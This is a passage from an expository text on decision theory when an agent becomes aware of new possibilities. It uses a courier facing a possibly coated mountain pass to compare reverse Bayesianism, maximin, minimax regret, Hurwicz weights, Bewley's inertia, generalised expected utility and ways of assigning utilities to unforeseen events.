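In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) separates *awareness revision*, in which the agent redraws her set of possibilities, from *belief extension*, in which she assigns probabilities over the new set. He thinks it is a mistake to treat awareness growth as a single event governed by a single rule. He takes Mahtani's cases to show that we need a theory of awareness revision before we can even state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism. The courier's two tables support him. With the same ratio rule and the same 0.4 for a coated pass, she crossed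 on one reading of "open" and took the road on the other, and the rule did not determine which reading she should use.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson rejects the premise that orthodox Bayesianism cannot handle new possibilities. Many philosophers accept it because the theory would need catch-all propositions, such as "none of the above", which they regard as defective. She thinks their argument fails. Orthodox Bayesianism implies that all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart, so an apparent expansion only divides up what the catch-all already covered. Steele and Stefánsson reply that an agent cannot define "everything else" without access to a complete set of possibilities, some of which, by assumption, she cannot describe. They admit that this objection may rule out too much, since people have beliefs about many things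 they cannot specify precisely. They therefore allow that an agent may use a catch-all, and deny only that rationality requires her to.

If de Canson is right, the courier does not have to take probability for an unforeseen state from "open" and "blocked", provided she reserved some for "something else". She still has to decide how much of that reserve belongs to coatings. The cinema case also remains a difficulty, because it was already a refinement and the ratio still changed. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew examines whether epistemologists' arguments for the standard way of responding to evidence can also support a rule for growing awareness. Some of these arguments appeal to the accuracy of beliefs and others to their practical consequences.

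## Decision rules for states without probabilities

The rules for carrying over old probabilities leave open how likely it is that an open pass is coated, and the courier still has to choose a route. Suppose she reads the discovery as a refinement and sees no connection between the residue and whether the pass is open, so "open" keeps its probability of 0.8. Suppose also that she puts the utility of crossing a coated pass at −20, a figure she would have to justify separately. Crossing then scores

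8(1 − q) + 0.8q × (−20) = 8 − 24q,

and the long road scores 6. Crossing is better when 8 − 24q is greater than 6, which means when *q* is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

She therefore only needs to know whether *q* is above or below 1/12. But she has never met this residue before and cannot rule out any value from 0 to 1. Crossing scores 8 at one extreme and −16 at the other. There are several rules for choosing in this position, and generalised expected utility, a framework in which beliefs and values need not be numbers, can represent them all.

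### Dominance and the even split

One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Few people would object to choosing a dominant act, but the courier doesn't have one. Crossing scores 10 to the road's 6 if the pass is clean, but it scores lower than the road if the pass is coated or blocked. Comparing expected scores at each value of *q* doesn't settle the choice either, because crossing has the higher expected score when *q* is below 1/12 and the road does when *q* is above it.

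She could instead set *q* at 1/2, following the *principle of insufficient reason*, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Crossing then scores −4, so she takes the road. The rule is attractive because it gives her an ordinary probability, so she can still calculate expected utilities and condition on evidence as before.

The main objection is that the answer depends on how the courier divides the possibilities. If she splits "coated" into "icy" and "oily" and gives a third each to clean, icy and oily, *q* rises to 2/3 and the score for crossing falls to −8. If she instead distinguishes twelve kinds of clean rock and lumps all coatings together, *q* is 1/13, crossing scores about 6.2, and she should cross. She made up her division a minute ago, without anything like the symmetry of a die's faces to support it.

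### Maximin and minimax regret

Under *maximin*, the courier compares the worst expected score of each option. The worst for crossing is −16 and the road always scores 6, so she takes the road. In the version that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, an agent has a set of probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes this as one of the earliest and best-known models of ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to bet on unknown probabilities. The rule's appeal is that it guarantees the courier an expected score of at least 6, whatever *q* turns out to be.

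The drawback of this guarantee is that the choice depends only on the worst case. If a quick delivery were worth 1,000 instead of 10, she would still take the road under maximin, because in the worst case every open pass is coated and the quick delivery never happens.

Maximin's recommendation also depends on which hazards the agent has thought of. Suppose the courier realises that the road might be coated too, with an equally unknown probability and an equally bad fall. The worst case for the road is now −20. The worst case for the pass is still −16, because there is a 0.2 chance that the pass is blocked and she never reaches the slippery part. Maximin now favours the pass because it might be blocked, which is an odd reason to choose it.

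*Minimax regret* takes lost opportunities into account. For each value of *q*, the regret of an act is how far it falls short of the best available act, and the rule selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. Crossing falls short of the road by 22 if *q* is 1, and the road falls short of crossing by 2 if *q* is 0. The courier therefore takes the road, but she would cross if a quick delivery were worth 1,000, because the road's largest regret would then be 794.

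Savage proposed minimax regret for decisions in large worlds, and Charles Manski defended it in 2013. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, calls it a non-starter because it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option the agent does not choose should not change her choice among the others. Suppose a customer offers the courier a large bonus for running across the pass. Running has a utility of 37.5 on clean rock, −50 on coated rock and 0 if the pass is blocked.

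| | Score if q = 0 | Score if q = 1 | Largest regret without the offer | Largest regret with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at a walk | 8 | −16 | 22 | 22 |
| Take the long road | 6 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| Run across | 30 | −40 | – | 46 |

Running has the largest regret, so the courier turns the offer down. But because she received it, she walks across the pass instead of taking the road. A defender of the rule could say that regret ought to depend on which options were available. Still, she seems to have learned nothing about the pass or the road that should change her mind.

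### Hurwicz's weights

In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst cases. He was a Polish-American economist who later shared the Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. Let α be the weight on the best case. Crossing then scores

8α − 16(1 − α) = 24α − 16,

which equals the road's 6 when α is 11/12. The courier crosses only if she gives the best case more weight than that. Maximin is the special case in which α is 0.

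The rule allows for differences in temperament, but it doesn't specify which weight to use. A courier also can't treat her weight as a belief about the coating. With an α of 1/4, she evaluates the crossing as if *q* were 3/4, but she would evaluate a bet that paid out on an open, coated pass as if *q* were 1/4.

Binmore argues that the weight should be one half. His theory is meant for an agent in nearly the courier's position. Her small world worked well until something surprised her. She has revised her list of states but does not yet have the experience to give the new ones probabilities. His example is a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table in Monte Carlo. She has worked out that people bet on "low" and "high", and gives each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player starts betting on odd and even, so she divides each of her two events in two. She knows only that the probability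 of "odd and low" is between 0 and the 1/2 she gave to "low".

These limits are the event's *lower* and *upper probability*. For the courier, "open and coated" has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.8, and so does "open and clean". Binmore replaces the missing probability of an event E with

π(E) = (1 − α) × lower probability + α × upper probability.

The number α is the value of a bet that pays 1 if event E happens and 0 if it does not. Some theorists explain people's dislike of bets with unknown odds by assuming that people have an α below one half.

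Binmore's main argument against unequal weights uses tosses of a weighted coin, but one toss of a fair coin shows the idea. The first bet pays 1 on heads. The second pays 1 on tails if the pass is open and coated, and on heads otherwise. Whatever the pass is like, each bet has an even chance of winning, so the courier should value them equally. Yet the second bet has a lower probability of 0.1, because "blocked and heads" is the only winning combination with a known probability, and an upper probability of 0.9. With an α of 1/4 she would value the second bet at 0.3 and the first at 0.5, and only an α of 1/2 gives both the same value.

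This is a good argument against weighting the upper and lower probabilities of events, but the courier weighted expected scores instead. In her calculation with 11/12, she worked out the expected score of each act at every *q* and weighted the highest and lowest, a method known as *α-maximin*. The second bet has an expected score of 0.5 at every *q*, so α makes no difference to its value. The coin argument therefore doesn't apply to a courier who uses this method and insists on a weight above 11/12, although she still has no particular reason for choosing that weight. Binmore adopted α-maximin in a 2009 book, but his later theory is not consistent with it.

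His other argument is that bets on the old events should keep their old values. His formula for evaluating acts, *expectant utility*, combines the utilities of the outcomes with the π of every set of states. An old bet on "open" now pays out in two states, clean and coated. For such bets to keep their values whatever the size of the prize, the π values of these two states must add up to 0.8. Each state has a π of 0.8α, so α must be one half. The courier's score for crossing is then −4, the same as under the even split.

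But this works only because "open" has exactly two parts. If she divides "coated" into icy and oily, no weight preserves the value of every old bet. On a scale that runs from −20 to 10, equal weights would lower the long road's score from 6 to about 5, though nothing about the road has changed. Binmore notes a similar oddity in the casino, where equal weights would give each number a π of 1/4 if the Martian distinguished all 36 numbers, and these would add up to 9. He accepts that the division into states matters, and uses the word "expectant" to suggest a stopgap until the agent knows more.

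### Keeping to the plan

Under every rule so far, the courier takes the road unless she puts nearly all her weight on the best case or divides clean rock very finely. In 1986 the Yale economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule under which she crosses. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) drops the axiom of completeness, which requires that an agent can rank any two acts. He sees no justification for it when probabilities are unknown. He proves that an agent who satisfies the remaining axioms has a set of probability distributions, and prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

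This leaves many pairs of acts that the agent cannot rank, and for these Bewley adds an assumption of *inertia*, which says that the agent keeps to the status quo unless she prefers an alternative. Bewley explicitly applies this to decision problems that arise "by surprise". The status quo is then the agent's existing plan, which she changes only if a new one is better under every admissible distribution.

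The courier was planning to cross the pass. The long road is better if *q* is above 1/12 but not if it is below, and she cannot rule out the lower values, so she crosses the pass as planned. If she had been on her way to the long road when she saw the residue, the same rule would have kept her on the road, even with the same beliefs and utilities.

If *q* can be exactly 0, the courier will cross however bad the fall is, because crossing is better at that value. Maximin, by contrast, ignores how good a quick delivery would be. In Bewley's theorem, every admissible distribution must give every state a positive probability, so the lowest value of *q* in the set is above 0, and she would turn back if the fall were bad enough. With *v* at −20, though, she turns back only if she can rule out every value of *q* up to 1/12.

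Bewley says that inertia, which favours the plan, is "not a consequence of rationality" but an extra assumption that a rational person may satisfy. His main defence is that it protects people with incomplete preferences from being exploited. Without it, the courier might pay a small fee to switch from the pass to the road, since she ranks neither above the other, and later pay another to switch back, ending up where she started with less money. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, likewise presents inertia as Bewley's way of preventing such inconsistent series of decisions.

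The defence shows that she needs a settled way of choosing between acts she cannot rank, but not that she should settle on carrying on. A standing policy of taking the road in such cases would protect her just as well. An agent who follows maximin does not have the problem, because she can rank all her acts.

Bewley also points out that inertia makes life simpler, because people change their plans less often and have fewer new options to consider. In his motivating cases, inertia looks cautious. An investor passes up a new opportunity that is hard to evaluate, and someone who is unsure of a risk does not buy or sell insurance against it. Both are uncertain about the new option, and declining it leaves them in a familiar position. The courier is instead uncertain about her old plan, so inertia leads her to take a risk by walking out onto rock that may be slippery.

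Another difficulty is that Bewley's rule still favours her plan after the discovery has undermined her only reason for it, a comparison that left out coatings. Perhaps "the status quo" should mean standing at the foot of the pass with the parcel. Crossing and taking the road would then both be departures from it, and inertia would favour neither. The rule allows this reading in ordinary life, but Bewley's formal version does not, because it identifies the status quo with planned behaviour.

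Bewley acknowledges a related weakness, which is that people cannot plan for everything. He therefore also proposes a looser rule for options that the agent could have anticipated but did not. In his example, a man borrows against an uncertain future income without considering that somebody may offer him insurance. When the offer comes, he declines because buying is not an improvement under every admissible probability. Had he allowed for even a tiny chance of the offer, he could have borrowed slightly more, planned to insure, and been better off under every admissible probability. Bewley concludes that the looser rule has to rest on the limits of human planning, and that these limits make the idea of rational behaviour itself ambiguous.

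Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, offer a different basis for staying with a plan. They ask when a person who sticks to a status quo without reconsidering it behaves as a fully rational agent would. In their model, she considers several theories, one of which is that her current choice is the best. She keeps that choice as long as this theory fits the cases she has seen better than any rival does. The courier's earlier crossings, if she has made any, would therefore count in favour of the pass, but only to the extent that they are evidence about crossing it when residue is present.

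### How a set of probabilities should change

The verdicts above depend heavily on letting *q* range from 0 to 1. If the courier could be sure that *q* was at most 0.05, crossing would score at least 6.8, and she would cross the pass under both maximin and minimax regret, as she already does under Bewley's rule. So it matters where the set of probabilities comes from. She began the day with a single distribution and now has many because of the residue.

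Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022) model this change in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*. Their agent maximises expected utility before the discovery and follows maximin over a set of distributions afterwards. They require that the original states stay unambiguous and keep their relative likelihoods, though the new states may be ambiguous. On the refinement reading, every distribution in the courier's new set gives "open" a probability of 0.8 and "blocked" 0.2, and the distributions differ only in how they divide the 0.8 between clean and coated.

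The model explains why people might prefer betting on old states to betting on new ones. If *q* can be anything, a bet that pays 1 on "open and coated" is worth 0 in the worst case, and so is a bet on "open and clean". A bet on "blocked" is worth 0.2. The courier would therefore rather bet on "blocked" than on either of the others, although at least one of them must have a probability of 0.4 or more.

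She can infer from these conditions that her ignorance is confined to what lies within "open". The conditions do not determine how wide the range for *q* should be, and her route depends on that width. If the highest admissible value is 0.05, she crosses, and if it is 0.1, the worst case is 5.6 and she takes the road. The conditions also keep the old 4 to 1 ratio, so they lead to the wrong answer if the residue is a sign of landslides. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid extend the model to an agent who already has a set of distributions before the discovery, and call the resulting rule *reverse full-Bayesianism*.

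*Ambiguity and awareness* (Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2020) describes an agent whose set of probability distributions shrinks as her awareness grows. She has several distributions because she is unaware of some facts, with one distribution for each way those facts could turn out. In the paper's example, a policymaker has to decide whether a cheap hygiene campaign will contain an epidemic or whether she needs to impose a quarantine. Trials abroad have produced success rates that differ too much to be due to chance. They differ because of household size, which she has not thought of. The campaign succeeds with probability 7/11 (about 0.64) where households are small and 9/26 (about 0.35) where they are large. Until she thinks of household size, she can only treat both figures as possible. Once she does, she can weight them by the probabilities of small and large households, 11/24 and 13/24,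 to get a single probability of 23/48 (about 0.48).

The two models suit different discoveries. Household size explains a disagreement that the policymaker had already noticed, whereas the courier had noticed nothing odd about the pass, and the residue raised a new question for her. Grant and colleagues also assume that a fully aware agent would have a single distribution, and the 11/24 comes from that distribution. The courier has no such source for *q*. If she had known for years that some couriers slip on the pass and others do not, Grant and colleagues' model would fit her better, since the residue might then explain the difference.

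Burkhard Schipper's preliminary note *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025) describes an agent who starts with several probability distributions and trusts some more than others. She gives each distribution a weight and acts on the one with the highest weight, an idea Schipper takes from Pietro Ortoleva. When she discovers a new possibility, she extends every distribution to the new states, keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If a distribution can be extended in several ways, she divides its weight among the extensions. She then acts on the extension with the highest weight.

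Suppose the courier gives a weight of 0.9 to a distribution in which the pass is open with probability 0.8, and 0.1 to a second in which that probability is only 0.4. In the morning she acts on the first. After seeing the residue, she divides the first distribution's weight equally among ten possible values of *q*, so each gets 0.09. For the second distribution she considers only one value, which keeps the whole 0.1 and now has the highest weight. She therefore acts as if the pass were probably blocked. Crossing can then score at most 4, so she takes the road. Schipper shows that this kind of reversal can happen however small the agent's initial doubt is.

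He suggests that the result may be either a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or a useful generalisation, since discovering that her old list of states was defective might well shake an agent's confidence in the beliefs she based on it. The second reading is attractive, but in the courier's case the reversal has little to do with the residue. If she had considered five values of *q* instead of ten, each would have had a weight of 0.18 and she would have kept her original distribution. As with the even split, the answer depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. If she averaged the distributions by weight instead of picking one, the probability of an open pass would be 0.76 both before and after the discovery.

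An agent with a set of distributions also has to update it on ordinary evidence, and *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* observes that there is no obvious way to do this. Under *full Bayesian updating*, the agent conditions every distribution in the set. Suppose the courier sees something that is twenty times as likely if an open pass is clean as if it is coated. A *q* of 0.5 falls to about 0.05. But a *q* of 0 or 1 does not change, so if she started with the full range, she still has it, and she still takes the road under maximin. The procedure does not let her use the evidence to judge which distributions to believe.

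Another procedure keeps only the distributions that made the evidence most likely. Here that leaves *q* = 0, so one favourable clue would remove all her doubts. If she had been willing to say at the start that *q* was between 0.05 and 0.5, full updating would have lowered the range to between about 0.003 and 0.048, which is entirely below 1/12. She could then have crossed under any rule that uses the whole range, provided that the 0.8 for "open" still held.

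## Generalised expected utility

The courier gives crossing the same score, 8 − 24q, under maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's weights and Bewley's rule. She compares that score with the road's 6 differently under each rule, so she can end up on different routes. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, the computer scientists Chu and Halpern describe a framework that makes this difference explicit, called *generalised expected utility*. It keeps the form of an expected-utility calculation, but the agent's beliefs and values need not be numbers, and she can combine them by operations other than multiplication and addition.

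### The parts of the framework

A *plausibility measure* replaces the probabilities. It assigns each event a plausibility, which can be a number, a pair of numbers or a word such as "unlikely". The impossible event must have the lowest plausibility and the certain event the highest, and an event must be at least as plausible as any event it includes. There are no other conditions, so two events can be incomparable, with neither at least as plausible as the other.

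Probabilities meet these conditions, and *Plausibility Measures* (Friedman and Halpern, 2013), which dates from 1995, shows that many proposed alternatives to probability do too. One alternative ranks events by how surprising they would be. An event with rank 0 is no surprise, and any event is as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen. The courier could use such a ranking to record that a coated pass would surprise her more than a blocked one, without giving a probability for either.

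Utilities can come from any set with a relation of "at least as good as", so they might be "terrible", "bad" and "terrific". Chu and Halpern do not require this relation to be transitive, because experiments suggest that people's preferences are sometimes intransitive.

A third set contains the values of acts. The operation ⊗ combines a plausibility with a utility to give a value, as multiplication does, and ⊕ combines two values into one, as addition does. The order and grouping of the terms must make no difference to ⊕. Combining the highest plausibility with a utility must give back that utility. The utilities must also count as values and keep their ranking, so that a sure outcome is worth what the agent thinks it is worth. The generalised expected utility of an act is then

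GEU(act) = Pl(act yields u₁) ⊗ u₁ ⊕ Pl(act yields u₂) ⊗ u₂ ⊕ …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the different utilities the act can yield, and Pl is the plausibility measure. If the plausibilities are probabilities, the utilities and values are real numbers, and the operations are × and +, this is ordinary expected utility, as in the courier's morning calculation.

Other choices of plausibility values and operations give other decision rules. Chu and Halpern encode maximin in *Great Expectations. Part II* by giving every event except the impossible one a plausibility of 1. Combining 1 with a utility leaves the utility unchanged, and ⊕ picks the smaller of two values. Crossing is then worth the smallest of 10, −20 and 0, which is −20, and the road is worth 6. This form of maximin uses no probabilities, not even the 0.8.

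### Encoding the courier's problem

The courier would rather keep the 0.8. She has one probability distribution for each value of *q* from 0 to 1, and she can turn the set into a single plausibility measure. If *q* could only be 0.05 or 0.5, the plausibility of "open and coated" would be the pair (0.04, 0.4). Crossing would be worth (6.8, −4) and the road (6, 6). When *q* can take any value from 0 to 1, each pair becomes a function of *q*.

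| | Plausibility | Utility of crossing | Plausibility ⊗ utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and clean | 0.8(1 − q) | 10 | 8(1 − q) |
| Open and coated | 0.8q | −20 | −16q |
| Blocked | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Here ⊗ multiplies a function by a utility, and ⊕ adds functions at each *q*. Crossing is worth 8(1 − q) − 16q = 8 − 24q, and the road is worth the constant function 6. The courier uses functions to describe her beliefs, so she doesn't have to invent a probability. One event is at least as plausible as another if its function is at least as high at every *q*. "Open and coated" and "blocked" are therefore incomparable, since 0.8q is below 0.2 when *q* is below 1/4 and above 0.2 when *q* is above 1/4.

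She still has to decide when one function is better than another, and each way of deciding gives a different rule.

| How she compares the functions | Crossing | Long road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every *q* (Bewley, without inertia) | 8 − 24q | 6 | Neither is better |
| By the lowest value (maximin) | −16 | 6 | Road |
| By the value at q = 1/2 (even split) | −4 | 6 | Road |
| By α × highest + (1 − α) × lowest (α-maximin) | 24α − 16 | 6 | Cross if α is above 11/12 |
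| By the largest shortfall from the better act, where less is better (minimax regret) | 22 | 2 | Road |

The table cannot include Bewley's inertia. Chu and Halpern define a decision problem by its acts, states and outcomes, together with the agent's utilities and any beliefs she has. This definition leaves out what she was planning to do, so under inertia the same problem could have two answers, depending on her plan.

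Chu and Halpern's encoding of regret for an agent without probabilities is peculiar because it puts information about the available acts into the plausibility measure. Let M(X) be the highest utility that any available act yields in any state in X. The plausibility of X is *e* raised to the power M(X) − M(all states), ⊗ subtracts the natural logarithm of the plausibility from the utility, and ⊕ picks the smaller value. The best the courier can get is 10 on clean rock and 6 on coated rock, so "open and coated" has a plausibility of e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Crossing then scores −16 and the road scores 6. Each score is 10 minus the act's largest regret.

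If a customer offers the bonus that makes running across clean rock worth 37.5, the plausibility of a coated pass drops to e^(−31.5). The encoding gives the right ranking, but its "plausibility" is not a belief, because it changes even though nobody has learned anything about the rock.

### Savage's postulates as constraints

Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on acts, even a cyclic one, has a representation in their framework. The proof treats each outcome as its own utility and each event as its own plausibility. The operation ⊗ pairs an event with an outcome, and ⊕ collects the pairs. The value of crossing is then "clean: quick delivery; coated: fall; blocked: wasted climb", which is a description of crossing. Since no two acts have the same description, the agent's preferences can serve as the ranking of values.

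Savage's theorem is informative because agents who violate his axioms have no representation of the kind he describes. Every agent has a generalised expected utility representation, so an observer learns nothing about an agent from the fact that she has one. Some conditions on the representation that look substantial also exclude nobody. Chu and Halpern show this for the condition that if one value is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same third value is added to both with ⊕.

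Other conditions do exclude some preferences. For each of Savage's first six postulates, Chu and Halpern state a matching condition on the parts of the framework. They prove that the agent's preferences satisfy the postulate exactly when her representation satisfies the condition, and the result holds for any selection of the six. (They leave out Savage's seventh postulate, which matters only for acts with infinitely many outcomes.)

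The sure-thing principle shows how the matching works. If two acts agree outside some event, their ranking must depend only on what they yield inside it. Let x₁ and x₂ be the values of two acts inside the event, and let y₁ and y₂ be values outside it. The matching condition is that

x₁ ⊕ y₁ ≤ x₂ ⊕ y₁ exactly when x₁ ⊕ y₂ ≤ x₂ ⊕ y₂.

This makes sense only if the value of an act splits into a part from inside the event and a part from outside it. Chu and Halpern therefore assume *additivity* for this postulate and two others. Additivity means that if two events cannot both happen, combining a utility with the plausibility that one or the other happens gives the same value as combining it with each event's plausibility and joining the results with ⊕. Probabilities satisfy this, and so do the courier's functions. *Belief functions* in general do not, because an agent who uses them can assign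 each of two events a degree of belief of 0 and still be certain that one of them will happen. The proof also assumes either that the agent ranks every function from states to outcomes that takes finitely many values, or that her available acts meet a technical condition. This assumption applies to every postulate except those on completeness and transitivity and the one requiring that she is not indifferent between all outcomes.

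The way the courier compares functions determines which postulates she satisfies. If she compares them by their lowest values, she can rank any two acts, but she violates the sure-thing principle. As before, she prefers a bet that pays 1 on "blocked" to one that pays 1 on "open and coated". Now let both bets also pay 1 if the pass is open and clean. The bet on "blocked" becomes 1 − 0.8*q*, which can be as low as 0.2, while the other becomes a constant 0.8, so her preference reverses, as in the pattern Ellsberg described. If she instead compares the functions at every *q*, she satisfies the sure-thing principle but cannot rank the bets. Fixing a single *q* would let her keep both completeness and the sure-thing principle, but she has no basis for choosing one.

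### Representing a whole rule

A preference relation is one agent's ranking in one decision problem. A decision rule is more general, since it gives a ranking for each combination of tastes and beliefs it covers. In Part II, Chu and Halpern ask which rules their framework can represent if they leave the agent's utilities and plausibilities as they are and adjust only the values, their ordering and the two operations. They prove that this is possible exactly when the rule satisfies two conditions:

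- It *respects utility*, which means that it ranks acts with a constant utility by that utility.
- It is *uniform*, which means that it treats acts with the same description alike. If the rule uses beliefs, the description of an act lists each utility it can yield and the plausibility of getting it. If the rule does not use beliefs, the description gives the act's utility in each state.

Uniformity is necessary because generalised expected utility depends only on an act's description, so two acts with the same description always have the same value. The proof that the conditions are sufficient uses the earlier trick, which takes each act's description as its value and uses the rule to rank the descriptions. Uniformity guarantees that the rule never ranks the same description in two different places.

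*Choquet expected utility*, which David Schmeidler proposed for beliefs that need not add up as probabilities do, fails the test. The agent starts from the worst utility an act can yield and adds each step up to a better one, weighted by her degree of belief that the act will yield at least that better utility. Suppose there are three states, and she is certain that one of the first two is the true one but gives each state on its own a degree of belief of 0. One act yields 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, and another yields 3, 2 and 1. For both acts, her degree of belief in getting each exact utility is 0, so the acts have the same description. But she is certain that the second act will yield at least 2, and her degree of belief that the first will do so is 0, so the second scores 2 and the first scores 1.

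To include such rules, Chu and Halpern use a weaker notion of representation, which lets them replace the utilities and plausibilities with others in the same order. They can then label each plausibility with its event and each utility with its outcome, so that different acts never share a description. In this weaker sense, the framework can represent every rule that ranks sure outcomes by their utilities. This is what it means to call generalised expected utility a "universal decision rule".

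Some economists use almost the same name for *rank-dependent* theories. John Quiggin's 1993 book on them is called *Generalized Expected Utility Theory*. An agent who follows such a theory has ordinary probabilities, but the weight she gives an outcome also depends on how it ranks among the act's other outcomes. If the courier knew that *q* was 0.5, crossing would bring a fall with probability 0.4, a wasted climb with probability 0.2 and a quick delivery with probability 0.4. Its rank-dependent value would be

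−20 + w(0.6) × 20 + w(0.4) × 10,

where *w* is a function that adjusts the probability of doing at least that well. If w(p) = p, this is the ordinary score of −4. If w(p) = p², it is −11.2, because the courier gives more weight to the bad outcomes. She needs to know *q* before she can calculate either figure, so the theory does not help with her problem. Chu and Halpern mention it as one rule among many for choosing between lotteries.

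### What the courier gains

The courier can write down what she believes and choose a rule later. If she then learns that *q* is at most 0.05, crossing is better at every admissible *q*, and she need not choose among the orderings in the table. She could also treat the utility of a coated crossing as unknown. If utilities are functions of *v*, crossing is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 0.8*qv*, a function of both unknowns. Chu and Halpern have designers of software agents in mind, because a set of probability distributions may fit a system's information better than a single distribution, and the system's users may prefer to describe their tastes in words.

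Chu and Halpern expect the complaint that a framework with room for every rule gives no reason to follow any of them. The courier, for example, has to choose how to order functions of *q* before she can use the framework to decide whether to cross. Chu and Halpern call the generality "a feature, not a bug" because they want a common setting for studying rules, to which a user can add constraints one at a time. Friedman and Halpern similarly defend plausibility measures as a minimal structure to which one can add more "as needed". *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) takes this approach, adding algebraic conditions to their measures.

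This reply works well for someone designing an agent that will make thousands of choices. The designer can require, for example, that the agent never ranks acts in a circle, and see which orderings remain. The reply helps the courier much less, because most of Savage's postulates concern how different choices fit together, and she has a single choice between two acts. The sure-thing principle applies only if she can also rank mixtures of them, such as crossing when the rock is clean and taking the road when it is not. She cannot choose that mixture without first finding out about the rock. If she does rank all such mixtures and accepts all six postulates, Savage's theorem gives her a single probability for each event, and so a value for *q*. She can therefore avoid having a *q* in this framework only if she gives up at least one postulate, and she has to decide which.

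### States built from the agent's own description

Generalised expected utility also takes the lists of states and outcomes as given. When the residue splits "open" in two, the courier has to set up a new decision problem, which the framework does not connect to the old one. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts instead from the way an agent describes her choices.

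In the theory of Blume and colleagues, the courier chooses among small programs. Her *primitive choices* are "cross" and "take the road", and her *tests* are yes-or-no questions such as "Is the pass open?". She can combine these into "if the pass is open, cross; otherwise take the road", and into longer programs with one "if" inside another. She ranks the programs, and Blume and colleagues construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from her ranking.

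The basic states are the possible combinations of answers to the tests. With *n* tests there are 2ⁿ combinations, minus any that the agent's background assumptions rule out. The courier has two combinations in the morning and up to four once she can ask "Is the pass coated?". A new test can only divide the old combinations, so on this approach discovering a test is always a refinement, as de Canson claims for awareness growth in general.

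The main axiom is *cancellation*. Suppose the courier likes "cross" at least as much as "if the pass is open, cross; otherwise take the road". These differ only in what she does when the pass is blocked. She must then like "if the pass is open, take the road; otherwise cross" at least as much as "take the road", because this pair differs in the same way. In general, if two lists of programs contain the same primitive choices equally often under every combination of answers, she cannot prefer each program in one list to its counterpart in the other.

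Blume and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies a version of this axiom exactly when she maximises expected utility for some set of states and outcomes. If she can rank any two programs, a single probability distribution and a single utility function are enough. If she cannot, she has a set of distributions or a set of utility functions, and she ranks one program above another only when it ranks higher under every member of the set. A set of utility functions can mean that she has not had time to think through her tastes, which fits someone who has just noticed a strange coating on a rock.

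The construction leaves a lot of freedom in choosing both probabilities and outcomes. Suppose the courier ranks only four options, from best to worst: a sure prize, the prize if the pass is open, the prize if it is blocked, and no prize. Any probability above 1/2 for "open" fits this ranking, so nobody could recover her 0.8 from it. Blume and colleagues also warn that talk of beliefs and desires only makes sense here if something outside the theory justifies the chosen set of outcomes.

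*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the approach to the effects of acts. An agent can choose to make a statement true even if the statement leaves much open. For example, "get the parcel to the town" does not specify whether the courier falls on the way. People form preferences among such vague acts all the time, but in Savage's theory an agent must first specify the outcome of each act in every state.

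In Blume and colleagues' theory, an agent can learn the answer to a test or learn more about her own preferences by settling a comparison she had left open. Blume and colleagues show that she can handle both kinds of learning by conditioning. But they leave to future work the case where she becomes aware of a new test, as the courier does when she first thinks to ask whether the pass is coated. Her old ranking covers only programs without that question, so she has to form new preferences about the programs that contain it.

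## Where utilities for new outcomes come from

The courier has been using −20 as the utility of crossing a coated pass, and she has never justified the figure. On the refinement reading, crossing scores 8(1 − q) + 0.8qv. This beats the road's 6 when

v > 10 − 2.5/q.

If *q* is 0.1, she only has to decide whether *v* is above −15, and if *q* is 0.5, whether it is above 5. A rough value is often enough, but she still needs some basis for it.

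### The same utility under every act

The easiest approach is to assume that all acts turn out equally well if something unforeseen happens. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, describes this as common practice. The analyst lists the events she foresees, adds an entry for "something unforeseen", and gives every act the same utility for that entry. She can then compare the acts on the foreseen events alone.

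For the courier, this means setting *v* at 6, the utility of the road. If the coated pass is an expansion, the old states keep their 4 to 1 ratio, and she should cross however likely the coating is. If it is a refinement, crossing has an expected utility of 8 − 3.2*q*, and she should cross only if *q* is below 5/8. In that case the road can still be the better choice, because the coating makes a clean crossing less likely.

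Bordley objects that the utility of an act usually depends on a few characteristics of the event. An unforeseen event may match one foreseen event on nearly all of these characteristics and differ sharply from the others. Each act should then have about the same utility in the unforeseen event as in the one it matches. For example, if the residue is only a film of dust, crossing a coated pass is nearly as good as crossing a clean one, so a *v* of 6 is much too low.

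Betting raises the same difficulty. If a stranger offers the courier generous odds that the pass is open and equally generous odds that it is blocked, she may suspect a catch and refuse both bets. Her suspicion gives her a reason to refuse because a catch would cost her the stake only if she had bet. She would have no such reason if all acts were equally good in unforeseen events. Bordley concludes that *Dutch book* arguments do not apply when unforeseen events are possible. These arguments defend the laws of probability by showing that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

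### Borrowing from similar events

Bordley's alternative is to give an unforeseen event the utilities of the foreseen events it resembles. He finds them as follows:

1. List the characteristics that determine utility, with the most important first.
2. Rate the unforeseen event on each characteristic.
3. Look for foreseen events that match it on all of them. If there are none, drop the least important characteristic and look again.
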